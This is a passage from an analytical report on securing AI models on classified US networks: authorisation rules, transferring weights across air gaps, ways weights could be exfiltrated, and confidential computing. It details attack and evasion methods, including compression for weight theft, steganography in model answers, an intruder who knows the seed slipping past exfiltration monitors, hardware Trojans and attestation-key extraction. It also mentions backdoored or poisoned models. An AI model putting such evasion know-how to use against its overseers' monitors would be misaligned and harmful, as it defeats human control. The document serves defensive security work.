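| SP 800-53 | The catalogue of controls | NIST maintains it and agencies choose from it | Release 5.2.0, August 2025 |
| CNSSI 1253 | Ratings and minimum controls for national security systems | The system's owner, with the authorising official's approval | July 2022 |
| Instruction 8510.01 | The framework inside the Defense Department | The authorising official | July 2022 |
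| ICD 503 | Intelligence agencies' systems | The agency's head or a delegate | Issued in 2008 |
| IL6 | Clouds for information up to Secret | DISA, then the agency's authorising official | DISA's guide of 2025 |
| ICD 705 | SCIFs | An accrediting official | Issued in 2010 |

NIST revised its catalogue in 2025 mainly to make software updates and patches more secure and reliable. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* reorganised the governance of national security systems and set out the role of the NSA's director as their "National Manager". According to Security Buzz's *NSPM-12 Rewires the Governance of America's Most Sensitive Cyber Networks*, civilian agencies have historically defended such systems to a much lower standard than military and intelligence agencies, and the memorandum orders them to meet the same standard.

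### The Pentagon's replacement for its old process

In September 2025 the Department of War announced a replacement for the Risk Management Framework, a "construct" with five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations). Pentagon officials had promised for months to "blow up" the old framework, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. The department said the old framework relied too much on static checklists and manual work, which slowed new systems and left existing ones vulnerable. Under the construct, software is supposed to check systems continuously and show their condition on live dashboards, so that officials no longer depend on results from the day of the assessment.

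The old framework remains in place. Instruction 8510.01 appeared on CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) two months after the announcement, and in September 2026 it was still on the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*. DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* includes a training programme for "RMF practitioners", the people who work with the framework that the construct was supposed to replace. Price (2025) argues in *Understanding the DoD’s New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* that the construct's success depends on managing risk separately for the organisation, the mission and the system, a structure already in NIST's guidance. The construct therefore looks more like a faster way to run the old framework than a new framework, although individual offices may have changed more than the published rules.

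### Moving one model onto a Secret network

Suppose the developer finishes a new version of the model the fuel analyst uses, and the agency wants it on SIPRNet, inside an application that already has an ATO. Agencies don't publish the details of real transfers, so this example combines the department's rules with ordinary security practice.

The developer assembles the package on its own network. A terabyte of weights might be split into 200 files of five gigabytes each. The package also includes the program that runs the model, the software libraries it depends on, and small files that describe the model's structure and how to split text into tokens. A software bill of materials lists the components so that the agency can check them against known vulnerabilities.

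The developer then computes a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that is 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 format, whatever the file's size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. The developer signs a list of the fingerprints with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The agency should get that public key earlier and by another route, because an intruder who can swap the files could also swap a key that travels with them.

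Agency staff use an unclassified machine set aside for incoming software to verify the signature and scan the package for malware. Scanners mostly look for known malicious code and suspicious behaviour, so they are useful for checking the libraries but reveal very little about the weights, which are just numbers.

The file format matters because some formats can carry code as well as the model. Python's pickle format, long used to save models, can include instructions that run when the file is loaded, so an attacker can hide a program there without altering any weights. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. A checking program can confirm that the sizes add up and that the file contains nothing else, and it can reject any format that permits code. Dave Wajsgras argued in The Hacker News that agencies need proper inspection of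 this kind before commercial models enter classified networks. He has a commercial interest, since his company, Everfox, sells equipment for moving data between classification levels, but the risk from pickle files is real.

The package can cross the gap through a data diode, a device with a light transmitter on the unclassified side and only a receiver on the Secret side. This prevents any data from returning through it. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours. Because the receiver has no way to signal that data arrived damaged, the sender usually transmits extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors. Alternatively, a staff member can carry the package in on an approved drive, but this takes longer to organise and brings back the risk that Agent.btz exploited.

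On the Secret side, staff compute the fingerprints again and compare them with the signed list. A match shows that nobody has altered the files since the developer signed them. The fingerprints would still match if an intruder had compromised the developer earlier and poisoned the model before signing.

The team then tests the system on machines separate from those analysts use. It scans the servers and software, and asks the old and new versions of the model the same questions about documents, for which it already knows the answers. It also tries inputs that might mislead the model. If administrators fix a serious flaw found in a scan, DoD's guide requires the data scientists to retest the model, because a change to the machine can affect how the model runs.

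The new version does not need its own authorization to operate (ATO). The guide treats a model as a component, and only the system that hosts it needs an ATO. For the model, the team follows a shorter procedure called "Assess Only" and adds the results to the system's file, along with where the model came from, how the developer trained it, and what the scans and tests found. For a commercial model, some of that information can come only from the developer.

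Adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorisation, but the authorising official makes the final decision. If a new version of a model does the same job as the old one, the official can probably leave the existing authorisation in place. The official should be much more reluctant to do so if the new version can also run searches and change files by itself, because a mistake or a manipulated instruction could do more damage.

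Once the official agrees, administrators install the new version and keep the old one in case they need to restore it. Every later update goes through the same checks and transfer into the classified network, although a small patch needs less testing than a terabyte of new weights.

### Old versions in service

The transfer takes hours, but the wait before and after it can be much longer because the package may have to queue for a scan, a testing team, and then an official who is also responsible for other systems. Meanwhile, the analyst keeps using the old model, with any faults the developer has already corrected for commercial customers.

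Delay is more dangerous when the update fixes a security flaw in the surrounding software. Once a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code, which often shows them where the flaw was. An isolated network may run the vulnerable version for weeks after that, and a foreign service that can get code across the air gap could exploit the flaw during that time.

Other flaws remain in systems that are in use because an official has accepted them and scheduled their repair for a later date in the plan of action. The list of repairs can grow faster than staff complete them.

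### A component whose code doesn't explain its behaviour

Most of these checks come from ordinary software security, where a reviewer can read a program's code and, with enough effort, work out what it will do under a particular condition. Reviewers can also read the code that runs a language model, but the model's answers depend mostly on its weights, and nobody can yet read a trillion weights and predict how the model will treat an unusual report.

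DoD's guide recommends integrity checks, code review and supply-chain controls for models and their data. Integrity checks work just as well on weights as on code, because they only need to detect changes. Code review can't be applied to weights in the same way. Vulnerability scanning relies on a public catalogue of known flaws, which will not include a model's tendency to misjudge one kind of document.

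Testing is the main substitute, but a test set covers only a tiny part of the input a model will receive from users and documents, and a model with a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase can pass every test. Thiergart and colleagues call reliably detecting adversarial content, meaning data crafted to corrupt or manipulate a model, an open research problem.

According to the guide, there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" on which criteria are sufficient, so developers have to work out with the authorising official what to prove at each stage. Defence organisations may adapt the guide's advice as they see fit, and it does not apply to systems already in operation.

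A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 allows teams writing proprietary software to use only AI services that meet the guide's security requirements and have formal approval, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The suppliers must promise not to train public models on government data, and teams must record which models and versions they used. These rules cover only AI that helps write software, so they don't apply to the fuel analyst's application.

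NIST is developing more general guidance in the form of overlays, which are ready-made adaptations of the control catalogue to particular kinds of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, AI agents working alone or together, and AI developers. NIST hoped to publish the first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an outline, *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), for comment by mid-February. The outline covers predictive systems, such as those that classify or forecast, but not the language models that agencies have been installing. At the end of May, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), still listed no published overlay.

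The NSA's advice is older and more directly relevant. In April 2024 its AI security centre published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with US and allied partners, for organisations that run other companies' models on their own premises or in private clouds. It recommends inspecting an imported model in a secure development zone before using it, checking signatures and hashes, and storing weights in a tightly restricted area. A further guide in May 2025 covered the data that organisations use to train and run AI. Both documents are guidance, so an authorising official can require that they be followed but does not have to.

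In the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering model weights, tampering and poisoned training data, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). The Pentagon must put the framework into its contracts and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its assessment scheme for contractors. By July 2026 the document library of the Pentagon's chief information officer included a memo on suspending the scheme's second phase, so at least the certification route now looks uncertain.

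### Should approval be faster?

The best argument for faster approval is that slow approval is itself a security risk. A fully documented system with a year-old vulnerability is less secure than a thinly documented one with current patches. Officials also waste effort repeating one another's tests, so both the old framework and the new construct encourage reciprocity, where one official reuses the evidence that another has gathered. If a model has passed thorough tests at one headquarters, another headquarters can concentrate on what differs in its own use.

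The worry is that faster approval depends on automated checks, which cover only what a machine can measure. Software can check every hour whether a patch is in place or a file still matches its hash. It can also flag sudden changes in a model's behaviour, but it cannot establish that new weights will handle a rare but important kind of report correctly. Reciprocity also carries a risk, because a mistaken assessment can spread to every office that reuses it. In certain cases, DoD's guide lets officials accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system at all, provided they document the reasons.

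Neither side has much public evidence, such as counts of intrusions caused by late patches and by hasty approvals. But the argument for speed is much stronger for the software around the model than for the weights. A patch usually fixes a known flaw, and the team can test it quickly and reverse it if something breaks. New weights can change the system's behaviour everywhere at once, in ways that may not show up until someone has acted on a wrong answer. It would make sense to approve patches quickly and take longer over new weights, particularly when the new model can act on its own. None of the ten tenets in the Pentagon's announcement makes that distinction, so for now each authorising official decides whether to apply it.

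## How could model weights leave an isolated network?

Staff install a new model by moving a terabyte or more of weights across the air gap, and a thief has to move the same file back out. The thief must first copy the weights from a disk, a backup or the memory of the chips that run the model. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require open access to the whole file, so operators can put it behind an interface that takes questions and returns answers but offers no way to copy the weights. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's account, may be able to bypass the interface. The thief still has to get the copy out of the network, and the ways to do that depend largely on its size.

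### Hours or months

A model with one trillion weights at 16 bits each fills 2 terabytes. Operators often store weights at 8 bits, which halves the file size and the transfer time. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection, a common speed for an office network, moves the 2-terabyte file in about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer takes about 185 days. If a thief can compress the file to a sixteenth of its size, these times fall to about 17 minutes and 12 days.

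| Outgoing speed | 2 terabytes | Compressed 16 times (125 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 12 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 116 days |
| 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | 15 months |

An intruder can finish a four-hour transfer overnight, before anyone reads the logs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before people can react from leaks over days or weeks, which a security team has time to notice and stop. If a leak takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. The agency might also replace the model before the leak finishes, and the thief can't combine parts of the two versions.

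### How far can a thief compress a model?

Engineers routinely compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to be immediately usable. A thief can accept a file that is useless until someone repairs it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much smaller a model can get if it can be repaired afterward.

One compression method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, so the file only has to record which entry to use for each group. It then does the same to the remaining errors, up to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds an approximate set of weights and trains the model further to recover what the compression lost.

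The researchers tried this on two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The baseline was each model uncompressed, at 16 bits per weight. The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects where guessing earns about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
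| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5 |

The paper's headline figure of sixteenfold compression comes from the smaller model, but at 1.15 bits per weight the compression is closer to fourteenfold. That model lost only 1.6 points on the exam but became worse at predicting ordinary web text. Random weights given the same repair training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

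The larger model lost 22 points at elevenfold compression, but the researchers gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, against 1 billion for the smaller one, so this doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. The researchers suspect they are easier. When they compressed Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, to 0.1 bits per weight (160-fold), the rebuilt weights stayed close to the originals, but they never fully tested whether the rebuilt model worked. Nobody has published such a test on a model with a trillion weights either. Sixteenfold still seems a sensible planning assumption, because a defender who assumes less is relying on attackers not to improve on a first attempt.

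Brown and colleagues also assessed three defences. One, training a model to resist compression, raised the attacker's cost by only 3% to 10%. Another keeps transforming the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't match. A capable thief can undo much of this transformation mathematically. The researchers recovered a usable layer that way, although rebuilding a whole model looked much harder.

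They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records where and when that copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, but they didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark can't prevent theft, and it helps only if the owner can examine the stolen copy, which a foreign service is unlikely to allow.

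### Drives and approved transfers

Compression hardly matters to someone who can copy the weights onto a portable drive, because a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Brown and colleagues leave this case out of their calculations, which assume an attacker who can reach the server only over a network.

Agencies use media control to keep people from carrying weights out on storage devices. Administrators disable the ports on most machines, allow only registered and encrypted drives on the rest, and record every file copied. Encryption protects the data on a lost drive, but it doesn't stop a thief who has the key. Requiring a second person to approve each copy makes it harder for an insider to act alone, though catching a trusted employee who carries a drive out depends partly on watching people. Media control also has to cover backup tapes and failed disks, which may still hold the weights when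 a technician removes them from a server.

A classified network also needs approved ways to send data out, for example to release a report to an ally or pass a warning to units on a less classified network. A data diode that points inward can't carry this traffic, so the agency can install a separate one-way device for outgoing data, with a filter in front of it. The filter accepts only the expected kinds of message, may rebuild each one to remove anything hidden in its formatting, and passes doubtful cases to a person. It should reject a 2-terabyte file immediately. An intruder would have to spread the weights over an enormous number of normal-looking messages, which is much slower and gives the filter many more chances to catch one.

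NIST's control on exfiltration also calls for organisations to test regularly whether they can get data past their own defences. Each organisation decides how often to run these tests. Thiergart and colleagues build on this control in their draft standard for AI developers.

### Links between sites

A foreign service could also tap a line between two data centres and collect weights in transit. Encryption is the main protection, but an encryption device can have a flaw, or a spy can work for its manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want every link to pass through at least two encryptors from different manufacturers, following the NSA's "Rule of Two". Each device adds its own layer of encryption, so a spy who defeats one product still gets only encrypted data.

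Buying from two manufacturers doesn't help if the weakness is in an encryption method that both products use. The NSA recently warned of this kind of problem. Government agencies can also buy "Type 1" encryptors, which the NSA certifies to a higher standard than the draft requires of companies. The draft adds hardened conduit with alarms even for encrypted traffic, whereas ordinary SCIF rules require it only for unencrypted traffic. The draft still lists as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states.

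Encryptors protect data only from people outside the link. If an intruder on the network sends the weights to another approved site, the encryptors protect the stolen file in transit like any other traffic. The receiving site may have looser rules on removable drives.

### Suppliers and stray signals

A supplier can open a route that no administrator knows about. A foreign service might alter a network card at the factory, or recruit someone at the company that repairs the servers. Thiergart and colleagues call for a ranked inventory of suppliers, lists of approved manufacturers, and inspection of critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. To get the weights out of the building, an altered part still needs a drive, a network link or some signal that passes through the walls.

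The changing currents in all electronic equipment produce weak radio waves and small variations in the power supply, and a sensitive receiver can sometimes recover data from them. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its work on this problem and the resulting protective standards. The measures include radio shielding around the room, dedicated equipment that smooths the power supply, and a ban on wireless devices. The draft standard also calls for shielded cabinets around machines that process weights. Accidental leakage tends to be slow and noisy, so it threatens passwords and encryption keys far more than a 2-terabyte file.

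A component built to transmit can leak weights much more effectively than one that was not. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, Sorbonne University, 2025) demonstrates this with a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuits. The Trojan reads a model's weights from memory and hides them in the device's normal Wi-Fi traffic. Every Wi-Fi frame opens with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver synchronise. The Trojan alters this pattern too slightly to disturb the intended receiver, but a nearby attacker with a modified receiver can recover one byte from each frame.

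The attack leaked up to 3,105 bytes per second on a busy connection. At that rate, the largest model in the demonstration, a 21.9-megabyte image classifier, took 1 hour and 58 minutes to leak. The stolen copy performed as well as the original when the signal was strong. With a weaker signal, the attacker had to receive the whole model up to nine times and take a majority vote on each bit.

The Trojan was also hard to find. It raised the share of the chip's logic in use only from 31% to 32%, and most detection methods need the design files or a chip known to be clean, which buyers rarely have. A detector trained on recordings of known hidden channels can catch this one but may miss one with a new design.

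The demonstration falls far short of stealing a large model from a data centre. The researchers' board was too small to include an AI chip, so they supplied the weights from outside. Sending 2 terabytes at the same speed would take about 20 years. The attacker has to stay within Wi-Fi range, roughly 30 to 50 metres indoors, and a properly built classified facility has shielded walls and no Wi-Fi traffic to hide the data in. Large models also run across many chips, so a single altered chip would have access to only part of the weights. The demonstration is more relevant to drones and handheld devices that run small models in the field and normally communicate by radio.

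It does show that a buyer can learn little by testing a finished chip. In a data centre, a malicious chip would probably try to send the weights over the wired network, which is much faster than the Wi-Fi channel unless something limits the outgoing traffic.

### A hard limit on outgoing data

Most controls stop one method of theft and fail if the intruder finds another. A cap on outgoing bandwidth limits every method that uses the capped connection. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network.

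Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap at the boundary of an inner zone that contains the machines with direct access to the weights. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's password could change a software setting. A hardware limit would still restrict how fast data can leave, even if the intruder had switched off the alarms and disguised the data so that no filter recognised it.

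Capping the rate of outgoing data depends on answers being tiny compared with weights. An answer of 500 tokens is about 2 kilobytes, or 16,000 bits. A cap of 100 kilobits per second allows about 540,000 such answers a day, while 2 terabytes of weights would take five years to leave. If a thief compressed the weights to one-sixteenth of their size, they could leave in 116 days. To get back to five years, the agency would have to lower the cap to about 6 kilobits per second, or roughly 34,000 answers a day, which could be enough for a headquarters but not for the whole department. These times are worst cases for the defender because they assume the thief uses the entire connection, which would block the analysts' answers and attract attention.

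Operators can also shrink the answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that ordinary language generally compresses better than weights do, so compressing the answers allows a lower cap. It also suggests having the most capable model send only a few bits of guidance across the boundary to a weaker model, which writes the full text. Thiergart and colleagues propose removing the model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves. Video is a much bigger problem because, on the assumptions of Brown and colleagues, half an hour of it takes 9 gigabits, more than 37,000 times as much as ten pages of text.

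The cap interferes most with training. When several data centres train one model together, they repeatedly exchange corrections to its weights, and a full set of corrections can be as large as the model itself. At 100 kilobits per second, one exchange could take years. The draft standard would require anything above the cap to be moved on encrypted physical media, and acknowledges that training across sites may then be infeasible. It suggests exchanging corrections once a day by physical media, but calls the idea speculative.

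The cap on outgoing data causes few problems for an agency that only runs finished models, because updates from the developer can still come in at full speed. But if the agency fine-tunes a model at one site, it has to send the weights on drives to use the model at five others or to keep a backup in another building. Each trip brings back the removable-media problem and gives staff a legitimate reason to carry the weights.

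Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a limit, saying it should depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker. No realistic limit would protect the agency's documents, because even at 100 kilobits per second, ten pages of text can be sent out in under three seconds.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A capped connection still has to carry answers, and an intruder who controls the server can hide data in them, a technique called steganography. The software normally picks each token at random from the likely options. A tampered server could instead use the bits of a stolen file to make the choice. The answer would still read normally, but an accomplice who knew the scheme could recover the bits.

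On a public service, an accomplice only needs accounts to collect data hidden in the model's answers. Brown and colleagues assume up to 200,000 accounts, with stolen data making up a tenth of each answer's bits. At that rate, smuggling out a model with 1.8 trillion weights would take more than 16 years in text alone. It would take about six months with 32-fold compression, which is more than they achieved on either Qwen model. A classified network has no public accounts, so an accomplice would have to collect the hidden data from a cleared user's screen or from a report that the agency releases. This makes outgoing reports the most important place to check.

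Rinberg and colleagues propose checking answers by repeating the computation. A starting number, called a seed, determines the software's random choices, so a trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should choose the same tokens. The server rechecks a random sample of logged answers and flags any that differ too much from the tokens it would choose. Because it already has each full answer, it can check all the tokens at once, which is several times more efficient than generating them one by one.

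The two servers never match perfectly, because a chip's rounding depends slightly on the order in which it does the arithmetic. In the researchers' tests, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently without any tampering, and an intruder can hide data in those tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four open models tested, the method cut the amount of data that could leak undetected to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a large difference for whoever investigates the alarms.

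These results also assume that the intruder has not gained access to the trusted server or its logs, can't predict which answers the server will check, and has no other way to get the weights out. On a classified network, one team of administrators could easily end up running both the model and the server that checks it. The check would offer little protection unless the agency kept those jobs separate.

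Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that turning the 2025 method into a working alarm is difficult. They built an alarm that went off at the first token the method rated as dangerous. It missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, and it went off on nearly every stream of innocent traffic. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this tested only one simple way to use their method.

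Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead propose a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers and accounts for how easily rounding could explain each mismatch. They set it to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, provided that traffic and equipment don't change after calibration, and it raised none in their simulations. It detected every attack by an intruder without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knows the seed can limit tampering to tokens where rounding might plausibly have changed the choice, and the monitor had mixed results against such attacks. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected none of them within 250 answers, including one that leaked 0.03 bits per token.

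At that rate, leaking a trillion-weight model would take more than 30 trillion tokens of output, even after sixteenfold compression, so this would be an impractical way to steal one. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. With the right key, a foreign service could decrypt a copy of the weights it had already taken from a courier's drive or a tapped line. Agencies should therefore keep the keys for drives and links off the machines that run the model.

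## Can weights be protected while the chip is using them?

An agency can keep most keys away from the machines that run a model, but those machines need the key that decrypts the weights. The weights must be decrypted before use because computing on encrypted numbers is far too slow for a large model. When the server starts, its software decrypts the file and copies the weights into the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic, where they stay for as long as the model is in service.

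Three groups of people might reach the weights while the chip is using them. A host administrator, who has full rights over the server's operating system, can read almost anything in its main memory and can load an altered driver to copy what the GPUs hold. A cloud operator's staff also control the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. They can use it to read a customer's virtual machine without a password. A technician who opens the server can attach a device to its memory or cables.

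Chip makers offer confidential computing to protect weights in use. It is a set of hardware features that isolate part of a machine from whoever runs the rest. The isolated part is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each put a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, and Nvidia extends the protection to its GPUs.

### From start-up to decryption key

Protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer builds a secret key, called the hardware root of trust, into each chip. Software on the machine should not be able to read this key, and the chip accepts only firmware (its built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed.

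When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software before running it and stores the hash where that software can't change it. An administrator can still install an altered program, but its hash will differ from the approved one.

The next step is attestation. The chip puts these measurements in a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A separate computer, the verifier, checks the signature and compares the measurements with the agency's list of approved software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Blackwell systems as producing two reports, one for the virtual machine and one for the GPU. An isolated network can't fetch the manufacturer's certificates or its lists of revoked chips from the internet, so staff have to bring them across the air gap.

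If the reports pass, a key server sends the decryption key over an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's main memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold. The GPU blocks attempts to read its memory from outside. Encryption also covers the links between the processor and the GPUs, and those between GPUs.

| Step | Host administrator | Cloud operator | Someone with physical access |
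|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Can't install altered firmware | Can't pass off a simulated chip as a real one | Has to extract a key from the hardware |
| Measured start-up and attestation | Can't change the software and still pass the check | Can't substitute its own software and pass | Needs a stolen key to sign a false report |
| Key release | Gets only an encrypted file | Gets only encrypted backups | Gets only encrypted disks |
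| Isolated memory | Can't read the weights through the operating system | Can't read them through the hypervisor | Finds encrypted main memory but readable GPU memory |
| Encrypted links | Can't read the weights in transit | Can't read them in transit | Gets only encrypted traffic from a tapped link |

The table describes a system that works as designed. Even then, any of these people can switch the machine off, because confidential computing doesn't protect availability.

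A trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't protect the program inside it from the program's own administrators, as the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out. Someone with full rights inside the virtual machine can read the weights as easily as they could without the TEE. An agency can close this gap by approving only a version of the software that lets nobody log in. Adding a login would change the software's fingerprint, and the key server would then withhold the key.

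*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that confidential computing lets a developer run a model on someone else's hardware and keep control of the weights. That would suit a developer that can't see the machines on a classified network. But if the developer runs the key server, it can stop the model from restarting by withholding the key, which amounts to the "kill switch" that Anthropic told a court it didn't have. A defence agency will probably insist on running the key server itself, in which case the developer has to trust the agency's staff.

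Confidential computing also slows a model down. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites earlier measurements that put the added delay at roughly 10% to 20%, and notes that most models run without confidential computing.

### What today's AI chips lack

Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a standard in which the AI chip would protect itself even when an intruder controls the rest of the server. The chip would restrict which memory the host can reach, and no administrator could override those restrictions. It would block the host's access before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring access. A separate secure element on the chip would hold the keys.

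According to the draft, memory isolation and code checks on Nvidia's Blackwell depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, so an intruder who defeats the Intel or AMD protection also undermines Nvidia's. Commercial threat models (the lists of attacks that manufacturers design against) also exclude physical attacks, according to the draft. It calls for tamper protection wherever data sits unencrypted, including the GPU's memory and computing cores, and suggests that a chip could erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion.

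Signed software can leak weights too. An intruder who can't run new code might still run approved operations in an unexpected order, copying out data that no single operation would reveal. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips have no defence against this, and describe two possible remedies. The first is firmware that permits only an approved sequence of operations. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this and also means users don't have to trust the main processor. The second is to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify those, which needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software more complicated.

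Newer hardware has enlarged the protected zone. Jain and colleagues describe Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, as the largest single zone so far. A 2-terabyte model fits in one such rack, so an agency that only runs finished models could keep the weights inside the zone. Traffic between racks still travels outside it. A larger zone also doesn't by itself add tamper protection or encrypt the contents of GPU memory.

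### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that broke trusted execution environments (TEEs) with an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory module and its socket. All three exploited the way server chips encrypt main memory, though none extracted the weights of a language model.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, read encrypted memory traffic and worked out what some of it contained. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, let an attacker both read and change protected memory. Intel says both methods can expose the attestation keys of SGX, its older TEE, and that both assume direct access to the hardware. The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It works on servers with DDR4 memory, including ones that use AMD's SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, 2025), but current servers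 mostly use the newer DDR5.

The third attack, *TEE.fail*, also came largely from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and it works on DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment. Earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign reports for software running with no protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. On AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

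The Intel attack required opening the server and controlling its operating system. An outsider would struggle to do both in a guarded data centre, but a technician with an administrator's account can already do both.

Server chips encrypt identical data at the same address in the same way every time, so an observer can recognise repeats. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't fix this with an update to existing processors. Its earlier encryption for personal computers avoided the weakness but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, against up to 1 terabyte on servers. Intel and AMD regard such attacks as out of scope. That is consistent with what they promised, but it doesn't help a customer worried about its own technicians.

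Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor from 2021, that extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation key. A locked room doesn't prevent this attack if the attacker can already run code on the machine.

A stolen attestation key can also let an attacker work outside the guarded building. A foreign service could buy the same model of server, take its time extracting the key, and use it to forge a report that makes its own machine look like an approved one. On a classified network, it would still need someone to connect that machine or pass messages to the key server. But the key server would accept the report if it checked only that the chip was genuine and the software approved.

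As a remedy, *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identity number of each of its processors, and that the verifier reject any processor without one. The extra check took only about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer, which is useful on a network where outside updates arrive late. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors. The certificates stop an outsider's machine from posing as the agency's, but the paper does not address attackers who can physically access the agency's own machines or tamper with them before delivery.

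### Scrambling the weights in memory

Attackers who copy GPU memory don't have to break any encryption, because the weights are readable there. Software normally stores each layer of a model in large, continuous blocks and a predictable order, so a raw copy is fairly easy to turn back into a working model.

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to break up this pattern. It loads the layers in random order and scatters them across memory in 2-megabyte pages. It can move the pages again while the model is running, and it fills the link to the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow an intruder's copying.

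The researchers copied the memory of an unprotected GPU and put the pieces in order by trying different arrangements. They reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, they couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. They also tested CloakLM against an attack that reconstructs a model from traffic between the processor and the GPU. Scrambling cut the accuracy of a stolen copy of a small image classifier from about 90% to 50%. This test used simulated traffic rather than traffic captured by a device on a real link.

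The protections added little delay on the models tested, which had between 8 billion and 30 billion weights. The models answered as quickly as before. The meaningless traffic added 9.1 seconds to loading for the smallest model and 35.5 seconds for the largest. At that rate, a trillion-weight model on one link would take about 20 minutes longer to load, which is tolerable for a server that then runs for weeks. Rearranging the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and doing so once every 1,500 processing steps did not reduce overall performance.

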